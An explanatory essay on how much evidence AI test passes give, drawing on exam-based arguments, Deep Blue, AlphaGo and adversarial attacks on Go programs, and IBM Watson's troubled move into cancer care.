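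Someone who would have counted a fail against a machine must therefore count a pass in its favour. The two changes in belief need not be equal, and their sizes depend on what the person expected. In both versions of the example, a fail lowers the person's belief by about nine percentage points. If the person thought a pass slightly more likely than not, a pass should raise that belief by about seven points. If they gave the machine an 11 per cent chance of passing, as the student figures imply, a pass should raise it by 74. So the people who should change their minds most are critics who were confident that the machine would fail and would have given that failure a lot of weight.

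### Moving goalposts

Critics of AI are often accused of not changing their minds when a machine passes a test. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defines the "AI effect" as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and to decide that it doesn't once a machine succeeds. Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a machine should try to pass for human in conversation, expected experts to explain success away, because people are seldom inclined to see intelligence in behaviour they can predict. Chess is the usual example. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), it counted as a good measure of intelligence until programs beat the masters by mechanically exploring possible moves.

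A critic who behaves like this breaks the balance rule, but the charge is harder to prove than it seems. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote of "a chorus of critics" who greeted each advance by saying that it wasn't thinking, but the critics who dismissed chess afterwards may not be the ones who had praised it as a test. The charge can be proved only against someone who said beforehand what would persuade them. Caplan did roughly that when he agreed to the terms of his bet, and he did change his mind.

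Two psychologists at Stanford, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, looked for the effect in ordinary people. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they had about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, and then rate how essential 20 attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes such as personality, morality and relationships. The psychologists had also predicted that these readers would give lower ratings to logic and language, but they did not. The readers were judging what makes someone human, which is a different question from what shows intelligence.

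The critics' best reply is that a pass can reveal an unforeseen way of succeeding. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a strong human chess player must be intelligent because nobody is born knowing chess, and she must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program gets its skill from its designers or from unlimited practice. He concludes that no single skill can demonstrate intelligence in a machine, except the skill of learning a broad range of new ones. On this view, critics who dropped chess as a test of intelligence had discovered that their estimate of 2 per cent was wrong.

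That is a legitimate discovery, but the critic needs evidence for it. Suppose she is initially 10 per cent confident that the machine has the ability and, independently, 10 per cent confident that the exam has a shortcut that would let any machine pass 95 per cent of the time. Without a shortcut, the student figures apply. A pass should raise her confidence in each to about 48 per cent, because either would explain it equally well. If she then looks inside the machine and finds the shortcut, her confidence in the ability should fall back to 10 per cent, and she is right to drop the test. She must also stop citing fails on it, since those are uninformative too. But if she assumes a shortcut after every pass without looking for one, she is reasoning like Spee's accusers.

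### Ability and pace

Gates expected an AI system to take years to score a 5 on the exam, but it took months. That surprise was evidence about how fast AI was improving. Suppose he had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that progress was much faster than his forecast implied. If a pass within months had a 50 per cent chance on that view and a 5 per cent chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 10, and his belief in fast progress should rise to about 71 per cent. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the exam tests reasoning, because his forecast was also about the exam.

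It matters what was improving. If OpenAI had trained the model on Khan Academy's questions, the early pass may partly show how quickly a developer can prepare a model for an exam. Gates should then have expected machines to pass many more exams soon, but not necessarily to make new medicines. That would still be a large update. An early pass may also mean that the model was already closer to passing than he knew. Two results on the same test are better evidence of speed, and Caplan had these after marking ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the same midterm. *Frontier Lag* credits AISI with a similar approach, which treats any one benchmark result as a snapshot and looks for the trajectory across results.

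### The case for taking passes at face value

A sceptic can always protect her doubts by raising her estimate of how often machines pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) resist this move in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature. They work at the University of California San Diego, in fields that range from philosophy to machine learning, and conclude that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Erika Johnson, who summarised their argument for the university, says they judge machines as we judge people. We credit a colleague with understanding by talking to her and seeing what problems she can solve, without examining her brain.

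Chen and his co-authors arrange this evidence in tiers. The lowest covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes a relevant experiment at their own university, in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the real people. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. In early 2026, Chen and his co-authors judged that the best models had reached the expert tier. They answer the objection that models make things up by saying that people have false memories. When others object that models lack bodies, they cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised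 speech.

The variety of these passes makes the argument strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, and a leaked biology exam paper can't explain a good conversation or an olympiad medal. If the passes are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Even with a ratio of 1.9 each, five passes would raise a 10 per cent belief to 73 per cent, and ten would raise it to 99 per cent.

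Vannacci (2026) replied in Nature, in *AI and the human mind*, that the comparison with people is unfair because we have a rival explanation for a language model's performance, that its builders trained it to predict text, but none for human intelligence. This is a good reason to think that a machine may pass without having the ability. But Vannacci also asks for behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. No machine could meet that demand, since everything it does comes from its mechanism. A complete account of the neurons behind a student's answer wouldn't show that she had failed to understand the question. Knowing that a model learned by predicting text doesn't tell us what it learned to do in order to predict well.

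### Correlated passes

The larger problem for Chen and his co-authors is that their multiplication works only if, among machines without the ability, passing one exam makes passing the next no more likely. A machine that passed biology because it had absorbed thousands of published questions has probably absorbed the chemistry ones too. If such a machine passes each exam after the first 90 per cent of the time, while a machine with the ability still passes 95 per cent of the time, each further pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06.

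| Exams passed | Belief if the passes are independent | Belief if they are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 5 | 73% | 21% |
| 10 | 99% | 26% |

Models' scores on different tests tend to rise together, so the truth is probably some way from the middle column. Chen and his co-authors could answer that a single cause behind good conversation, olympiad proofs and practical reasoning would be hard to distinguish from general intelligence. People's scores on different tests are also correlated, which psychologists often take as a sign of a general ability.

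The explanations predict different results on unfamiliar tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman performance with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within a single field. That wouldn't refute Chen and his co-authors, who don't require an intelligent system to be good at everything, but it would mean that an eleventh exam shows little about what else a machine can do. A better test would be a laboratory problem that has no published answer and doesn't resemble an exam question. If a machine with the ability would solve such a problem 95 per cent of the time, and one that had passed ten exams without the ability only 10 per cent of the time, a single success would raise an observer's belief that the machine has the ability from 26 per cent to about 77 per cent.

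## Historical cases: chess and Go

Researchers used chess and then Go as milestones long before anyone gave a machine a biology exam, and several wrote down what a win would show. A machine beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the best Go players in 2016. Enough time has passed to compare the researchers' expectations with what followed.

### What a chess champion would show

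Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the first article on programming a computer to play chess in 1950. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) explains why the game appealed to him. Its rules and goal are exact, and it is neither trivial nor impossibly hard. People also thought that chess required thinking, so Shannon expected a good chess program to force us either to accept that machines might think or to narrow our idea of thinking.

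In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon also predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the most specific prediction in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He thought no program built only for chess would ever be able to beat everyone. The programs that could would be "programs of general intelligence", and one might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. Davis, writing after the 1997 match in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, remembered finding the passage far-fetched even in 1979.

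John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", made the more modest claim that chess is the Drosophila, or fruit fly, of AI. McCarthy (1989) credits the phrase to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who may have used it to answer physicists who complained that his chess match was using up their computer time. Geneticists study fruit flies because they are cheap and breed quickly, and many findings about them apply to other animals. Chess could similarly be a convenient way to study how thinking works. On this view, a win would matter less than what researchers learned while working towards it.

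All these hopes depended on the premise that mastering chess requires abilities that are useful elsewhere. That is roughly true of people, for the reason Chollet gives, but nobody had shown that it was true of machines.

### How Deep Blue played

IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, used a narrower method. To choose a move, it listed the legal moves in the current position, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on. This tree of moves quickly becomes too big to search completely. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, counting both players', so there are roughly $35^{80}$, or $10^{123}$, possible sequences.

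Deep Blue therefore stopped some way down the tree and used a formula, called an evaluation function, to score the positions there. A simple formula gives one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen, then adjusts for things like the king's safety. Deep Blue's formula was much more elaborate, and its engineers tuned it with the help of a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin.

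The program then worked back up the tree to the current position. If $V(s)$ is the value of position $s$ to the machine, the rule was:

$$V(s)=\begin{cases}\text{score from the formula} & \text{if the search stops at } s\\ \max V(s') & \text{if the machine is to move}\\ \min V(s') & \text{if the opponent is to move}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ ranges over the positions reachable in one move. This rule, called minimax, assumes that the program will always pick the best move for itself and that its opponent will always pick the worst one for the program. Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of the computation without changing the result. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move loses a rook to the opponent's first reply. It can drop the second move at once, because checking more replies could not raise that move's score.

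Most of Deep Blue's advantage came from searching very fast. Its 480 custom chips, useful only for chess and spread over 30 processors, could together evaluate 200 million positions a second, which let it look six to eight moves ahead on average. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who designed the machine, also credit its search extensions, which followed the critical lines further than the rest, and its database of grandmaster games. It could also choose its first moves from a book of openings that grandmasters had prepared.

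Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. In May 1997 he lost the rematch against an upgraded version 3½–2½, resigning the sixth and last game after only 19 moves.

### What the chess match warranted

Hofstadter had abandoned his prediction before the rematch. In 1996, when Deep Blue had won just one game against Kasparov, he said that he used to think chess required thought, but now saw that "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess", as one can fly without flapping wings. The Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott had told his students a year before Deep Blue's 1997 victory that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. When people rushed to explain that the winner was not intelligent, he replied in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) that an aeroplane really does fly, though it doesn't flap its wings.

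People disagreed about whether to call what Deep Blue did "thinking", but the label hardly affects what the win was evidence of. The system was no use for anything except chess. Its evaluation function scored chess positions, and its chips could not have played draughts. Newell, Shaw and Simon had expected a successful chess machine to reveal the core of human intellect, but Deep Blue showed that a machine can win at chess without it.

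IBM stated on its website that Deep Blue didn't use AI. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, called this inaccurate and harmful to the field. He was right that Deep Blue used AI, since it relied on minimax search, which AI researchers had been developing since the 1950s. But a machine can use AI techniques without having general intelligence.

Even Kasparov read too much into Deep Blue's moves. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he described a pawn sacrifice in the first game of the 1996 match as "a wonderful and extremely human move". A strong player makes such a sacrifice on a feeling that the position will make up for the lost pawn. Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find a way to win the pawn back. In 1997 another odd move unsettled him because it seemed to show either human interference or creativity. Distillations,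 a history of science magazine, reports that Campbell eventually revealed that a glitch in the program had caused it. Kasparov's expertise didn't prevent these misreadings because he knew only how people come to make such moves.

McCarthy thought that the scientific opportunity had been wasted. He had already complained that chess programming had become a sport and a business (McCarthy, 1989). After the match, he wrote in *AI as Sport* (Science, 1997) that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 "on breeding racing Drosophila". We would have some science, he said, but mainly very fast fruit flies. He described some human methods that programmers had dropped or never managed to reproduce. People look only at promising moves, don't keep rejecting the same bad idea in slightly different positions, and divide the board into regions that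 they think about separately. If someone joined four chessboards into one wide board, people would play almost as well, but a program like Deep Blue would hardly be able to look ahead.

Ensmenger explains why programmers chose minimax anyway. Minimax programs were easy to write and hard to break, and they improved whenever hardware got faster. Chess already had tournaments and a rating system to show the improvement, which was valuable in a field where researchers had often failed to keep their promises. The drawback was that computer chess produced few theoretical insights. IBM dismantled Deep Blue soon after the match. Chess programs kept improving, and Kasparov has noted that a phone app can now be stronger than the machine that beat him.

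The match gave good reason to believe that fast search plus a good scoring formula can beat any person at chess. It was poor evidence that AI progress in general had sped up, because chess programs had been getting stronger for decades as their hardware improved.

An earlier match had already shown how little a game can settle. In 1965, as part of a broad attack on AI, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers arranged for him to play a newer program, MacHack. He lost badly, and they cited the game against him for years. But Dreyfus had never claimed to be good at chess, and his argument was about whether such methods could lead to general intelligence.

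### A hundred years for Go

After 1997, critics said chess had been an easy target and Go would be the real test, as Smithsonian recounts. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), which appeared eleven weeks after Kasparov's defeat, predicted that a win over a human champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and fan of the game, thought such a win might take a hundred years or more.

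These forecasters had better arguments than the chess enthusiasts of the 1950s, because they could explain why Deep Blue's method would not work for Go. A Go player chooses among about 200 moves per turn on average, compared with 35 in chess. The newspaper estimated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to search as far ahead for one Go move. Even then, the search would be of little use, because nobody knew how to write a formula for scoring Go positions. All the stones are identical, so a program cannot add up the values of the pieces as it can in chess, and a single stone can decide whether a whole group lives or dies. Expert players judge such positions by recognising patterns. David Fotland, who had given his program about 1,100 patterns by hand, concluded that a Go program would have to "play smart like a person".

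McCarthy similarly argued that Go programs were weak because dividing the board into regions was "absolutely necessary for Go" and nobody knew how to make computers do it well.

People who thought a machine would have to play Go as humans do were right that Deep Blue's method would not work, but they overlooked other methods. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who created one of the best Go programs, guessed that a machine would need about ten more years to beat a top player without a head start, although he added that he didn't like making predictions. A machine did so two years later.

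### How AlphaGo played

The winning program, AlphaGo, came from DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how it worked. AlphaGo also searched a tree of moves, but it used neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to decide which branches to examine and how to judge them.

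DeepMind's researchers first trained a "policy network" to predict strong human players' moves, using 30 million positions from games on an internet server. It predicted the expert's move in new positions 57 per cent of the time. The previous record was 44 per cent.

To train the network to win rather than just predict human moves, the researchers then made a copy of it play against earlier versions of itself. After each game they adjusted it to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a reward. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent of games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated 100,000 games before every move.

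Next, AlphaGo's developers trained a "value network" to estimate who would win from a given position, a task for which nobody had been able to write a scoring formula. When they first trained it on complete human games, it memorised how those games had ended, and its error was about twice as large on new positions as on the ones it had seen. They fixed this by generating 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game. Critics suspect that language models also rely on memorisation when they pass published exams, but developers of a Go program can avoid the problem by generating as many new positions as they like.

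During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time and keeps a record of the results. At each position $s$ it followed the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+u(s,a),\qquad u(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average result of that move so far, $P$ is the probability the policy network gave it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus $u$ steers the search towards moves that look promising but it has seldom tried. For example, a move with a probability of 40 per cent that the search has tried three times gets the same bonus as an untried move with a probability of 10 per cent. When a line reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. After many such explorations, it played the move it had tried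 most often.

*AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) says that Deep Blue searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. The following March it played Lee Sedol in Seoul. Lee had been the world's leading player for much of the previous decade, and he had said he was confident of winning, but he lost 4–1. He won the fourth game after playing an unexpected move to which AlphaGo responded badly.

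The match showed that a machine could learn to judge patterns that no programmer knew how to describe, which Hut and Fotland had thought would take something like a human mind. This is a narrower conclusion than the one implied by the newspaper's 1997 standard, that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. The win also came years earlier than specialists had expected, so unlike Deep Blue's, it was good evidence that machine learning was advancing faster than they had thought.

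### Did the match cause China's AI plan?

Go began in China, where more than 280 million people watched the match, according to Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor who used to run Google's Chinese business. His 2018 book *AI Superpowers* calls AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times in 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on politicians.

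In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China, and the authorities stopped Chinese outlets from showing the games live. That July the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan's goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan, about 150 billion dollars at the time.

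The dates only partly support the common claim that AlphaGo's victories prompted China's 2017 national AI plan. The Ke Jie match came less than two months before the plan, too short a time to draft a national strategy and get ministries to agree on it. The Seoul match, 16 months before the plan, is a more plausible cause, but Chinese leaders were already interested in AI by then. Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, had proposed a state-backed "China Brain" project in March 2015, and that July the State Council had named AI as one of eleven priorities in its Internet Plus policy.

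Governments with no special attachment to Go also published AI plans around this time. The White House released a report on the future of AI and a research strategy in October 2016, and Canada announced a national AI strategy in March 2017. China would probably have published a similar plan within a year or two even if Lee Sedol had won. The match may have made China's plan more ambitious or brought it forward. The professors' account supports that, but we can't determine from it how large the effect was.

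Investment also shifted quickly towards China. The research firm CB Insights estimated that Chinese companies received 48 per cent of the money invested in AI start-ups worldwide in 2017, up from about 11 per cent the year before. Some of the biggest sums went to SenseTime and Megvii, which sold facial recognition. A Go match was a weak reason to invest in facial recognition, but a relevant one, because AlphaGo treated the board as a 19-by-19 image and its networks were of the same broad type as those that recognise faces. Investors could have learned much more about those companies by testing their products on faces. Other things also happened in those two years, so the jump in funding doesn't show that the match persuaded anyone.

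### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gave a reason to doubt that AlphaGo understood Go. Even people who doubted that its win showed anything about intelligence in general would usually have agreed that it understood the game. The researchers attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available for download, which learns mainly by playing itself, as AlphaGo's successors do, and is far stronger than any person. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This program could query KataGo's network without limit but had no access to its internals.

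The attacker first learned to exploit the scoring rules. It left stray stones in KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while those stones still counted against KataGo. This worked 99.9 per cent of the time when KataGo didn't search. The result is weak evidence about KataGo's understanding, because the win depended on a scoring rule for computers. Human players would normally have agreed that the stray stones were dead.

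The researchers then blocked the trick and trained the attacker again. This time it found a real weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring, and it usually lost the game. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

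The attacker was terrible at Go, and even amateurs could beat it. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Game ratings can't represent such a circle. In the Elo system, which both chess and Go players use, the probability that player A beats player B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

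No single rating can describe the attacker, because it would have to be about 600 points above KataGo's for the attacker to win 97 per cent of its games, and also below an ordinary amateur's. A superhuman rating therefore measures how well a program does against opponents who are trying to play well, and we need separate evidence of how it does against other opponents.

DeepMind retired AlphaGo before anyone could try the ring attack on it, but the attack worked on other superhuman programs besides KataGo without further training. Wang and colleagues mention that another team beat a replica of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's more general successor, in 65 per cent of games while the replica was using search. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the ring attack and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer.

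It may seem unfair to conclude much from this attack. The attacker used up to 14 per cent as much computing power to find one weakness as KataGo's developers had used to train it. No human champion has faced an opponent who could practise against a frozen copy of her brain, and we don't know what such an opponent would find. People are also prone to optical illusions, which isn't evidence that they can't see.

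KataGo's continued losses after the discovery are harder to excuse, because a person who loses a ring of stones this way can understand what went wrong and avoid it. KataGo's developer added positions with such rings to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers that beat the improved versions with rings of a slightly different shape. They also put their own copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The defender learned to beat every attacker it had trained against, but new ones could still beat it.

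| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any defence against rings | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before any defence against rings | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on examples of rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

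Different attackers produced these figures, so we can't compare the rows exactly, but the defences seem to have helped when the program searched deeply. They did not remove the weakness, although the program reaches superhuman strength when searching only 64 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also built a professional-strength program on a different kind of neural network, to test whether the usual kind caused the weakness, and ring attacks beat that one too. They suspect self-play is the cause. A program that only plays itself seldom encounters such a position, so a faulty rule for judging whether a group is safe can survive millions of games.

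One of the first things a Go beginner learns is to judge whether a group of stones can escape capture. KataGo does this better than any professional in ordinary positions, but worse than an amateur when the stones form a ring. Superhuman programs understand Go if that means playing better than any person in a normal game. But saying that someone understands a subject usually implies that she won't make elementary mistakes in it. In that sense, the claim that these programs understand Go went beyond the evidence, and it failed even without being extended to other subjects.

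### What carried over to other problems

In January 2016, two months before the match in Seoul, Silver and Hassabis wrote that the most significant thing about AlphaGo was its use of general learning techniques instead of hand-made rules. They hoped these techniques could one day help with problems "from climate modelling to complex disease analysis".

Observers could have partly checked how general each system was by asking how much of it its builders would need to replace for a different game. Deep Blue's builders would have had to replace the chips, the evaluation function and the opening book, keeping little besides minimax. AlphaGo also contained some knowledge of Go, since the researchers had given its policy network extra information about each position. In the published results, the network predicted 57.0 per cent of expert moves with that information and 55.7 per cent from only the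 board and the move history, so nearly all its skill at prediction had come from learning. That made the claim of generality plausible, though AlphaGo still relied on a large collection of human games, and many problems have no comparable data.

DeepMind removed that dependence within two years. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules and self-play alone, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, with 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games. Its successor, MuZero, didn't need to be given the rules, and also learned dozens of Atari video games. A single method had mastered several games that programmers used to tackle one at a time, which is much better evidence of generality than winning any one of them.

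Some scientific systems build directly on this work. AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers used in much of computing, as a single-player game, and found methods that mathematicians had missed. AlphaProof used AlphaZero's kind of learning to write mathematical proofs that a computer could check. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

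The link to AlphaFold, DeepMind's most famous scientific system, is looser. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. DeepMind took up the problem soon after the match in Seoul, but AlphaFold learned mostly from protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out. It doesn't play against itself or search a tree of moves, as AlphaGo did. AlphaGo probably helped by giving DeepMind the confidence and the money to try.

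AlphaGo's method transferred best to problems where a computer could score each attempt quickly and without error. A program can determine who won a game of Go, and a proof checker can determine whether a proof is correct, so a system can learn from millions of reliably scored attempts. Most medical decisions can't be scored this way. A doctor can't replay a patient's illness to see which treatment works, and she may wait years to learn whether the one she chose was right.

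## Historical case: Jeopardy! and the move into medicine

In 2011, five years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the American television quiz Jeopardy!, and IBM was soon promoting it to hospitals as a way to improve cancer care. Some hospitals bought it, so we can compare what they expected with what they got.

### Why IBM chose a quiz show

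IBM wanted a successor to Deep Blue that would attract as much attention and be more relevant to its business. Its customers kept much of their knowledge in documents, and search engines gave them only a list of popular pages containing their keywords. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) argued that a machine able to find a precise answer and justify it could support professionals in many fields, including health care.

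On Jeopardy!, the host reads a clue phrased as a statement, and three contestants race to buzz in and name what it describes. A correct answer earns the clue's dollar value and a wrong one loses it, so contestants need to judge how likely they are to be right. The clues also cover a very broad range of topics. IBM's researchers found 2,500 types of answer in 20,000 clues, too many to build a database for each. An earlier IBM program, among the best of its day, got only 13 per cent of clues right after four weeks of adaptation.

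The researchers presented the contest as a test of whether a computer could match the best humans at a task "thought to require high levels of human intelligence". They added that the contest did not cover every aspect of question answering.

### One clue, step by step

One of their examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", to which the answer is Nixon.

Watson first parsed the clue and found the word that the answer would replace. Here that word is "He", so the answer should be a man. Watson then searched its stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and books for possible answers, without access to the web. It took as candidates the titles of encyclopedia articles it found and names from ordinary passages. This produced several hundred candidates, and a quick filter cut them to about 100.

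Next, Watson looked for evidence by searching again with each candidate added to the clue. One passage it found was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 programs then scored how well such evidence supported each candidate. A program that counted shared words gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score because both names are in the sentence. Another compared grammatical structure and scored Nixon higher, since he received the pardon and Ford granted it.

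Finally, Watson merged different names for the same answer and combined the scores into a single confidence, the estimated probability that the answer was right. It had learned how much weight to give each score from earlier clues with known answers. If $p$ is the confidence and $v$ the value of the clue, the expected gain from answering is

$$pv-(1-p)v=(2p-1)v$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is above one half. Whether Watson buzzed also depended on the state of the game, since a contestant who is far ahead can safely skip a risky clue.

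By 2010, Watson could answer the 70 per cent of clues it was most confident about and get about 85 per cent of those right. The method required a document that contained the answer, or at least its parts.

### What decided the match

Watson played Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, another of the show's greatest champions. The contest took place in January 2011 and aired a month later (Ferrucci, 2013). Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

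These totals exaggerate how much more Watson knew. Contestants may buzz only after the host finishes reading and a light comes on, and anyone who presses early is locked out for half a second. People have to react to the light or guess when it will appear, while Watson received an electronic signal and could trigger its buzzer almost at once. That is a large advantage among champions, who often all know the answer. Bets on a few special clues also affect the totals. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned that one or two games were too few to measure how well Watson answered questions. Their tests on more than 2,000 unseen clues, with no buzzer involved, are much better evidence.

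The clues also suited Watson's method. Most Jeopardy! answers are titles of encyclopedia articles, because the show asks mainly about well-known people, places and works. Watson therefore had a ready-made list of possible answers, and its main task was to find the article that fitted the clue. IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound, and clues that the host had to explain.

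### From quiz answers to cancer advice

The day after the win, IBM ran an advertisement about applying Watson's skills to "the rich, varied language of health care, finance, law and academia". *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* (Lohr, 2021) reports that the scientist behind Watson was urging caution inside the company. IBM's customers heard a more confident account. A slide presentation that year, David Boloker's *Building Watson*, contrasted a keyword-matching search engine with an expert that "Understands Question".

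MD Anderson Cancer Center, a large hospital in Houston, signed a contract with IBM in June 2012. The hospital planned an Oncology Expert Advisor that would read patients' records and the medical literature and help doctors elsewhere match MD Anderson's standard of care. In its announcement, MD Anderson (2013) described a new era of systems that "understand" the context of a question. That November, it told patients in *The future of cancer treatment and research* that its doctors would soon be using the system.

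MD Anderson never used the system to treat patients. According to CIO, a magazine for technology managers, the University of Texas's auditors found that the hospital had spent $62 million on it, including almost $40 million paid to IBM. By September 2016 nobody had piloted the system outside MD Anderson, and IBM had agreed with the university that it was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use".

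IBM had meanwhile developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT that appeared in Scientific American, found that these recommendations came entirely from training by Sloan Kettering's doctors. The program searched the literature only for articles to support the advice.

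Watson's Jeopardy! win was evidence about a different method from the one hospitals were buying. Watson won by finding answers in text, whereas Watson for Oncology reproduced the preferences of a few specialists. An exam score is better evidence about a student, because the person who took the exam is the same one who starts the next course.

A second investigation, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), described slides that IBM's deputy chief health officer, Andrew Norden, had presented in mid-2017. One or two doctors had trained the program for each type of cancer, using hypothetical patients, with 635 cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. In one example, the program recommended bevacizumab for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning that it can cause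 fatal haemorrhage. The slides did not mention harm to anyone, and Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this case was part of a system test and involved no real patient. It also defended the use of hypothetical cases, because records of past treatment go out of date when the standard of care changes.

### What the agreement rates measured

IBM's main evidence for the product was how often its advice matched doctors' advice. The best-known study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), reported 93 per cent agreement with a panel of specialists in Bengaluru, India. The panel had treated some of the 638 patients up to two years before Watson assessed them, so it reviewed the cases of disagreement again in the light of newer treatments. This was reasonable, but because the second review covered only disagreements, it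 could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Healthcare IT News' *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds*, an earlier report on the same patients, also gave a figure of 73 per cent from a separate retrospective analysis. Norden, a co-author of the study, described IBM's agreement studies in a presentation at the company as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

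The rate also depends on what counts as agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies and found a large difference in agreement between a lenient and a strict definition. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of the product and found very wide variation.

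| Source | Treatments counted as agreement | Agreement with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Somashekhar and colleagues | "Recommended" or "for consideration" | 93% |
| Zhou and colleagues | "Recommended" or "for consideration" | 82% |
| Zhou and colleagues | "Recommended" only | 53% |
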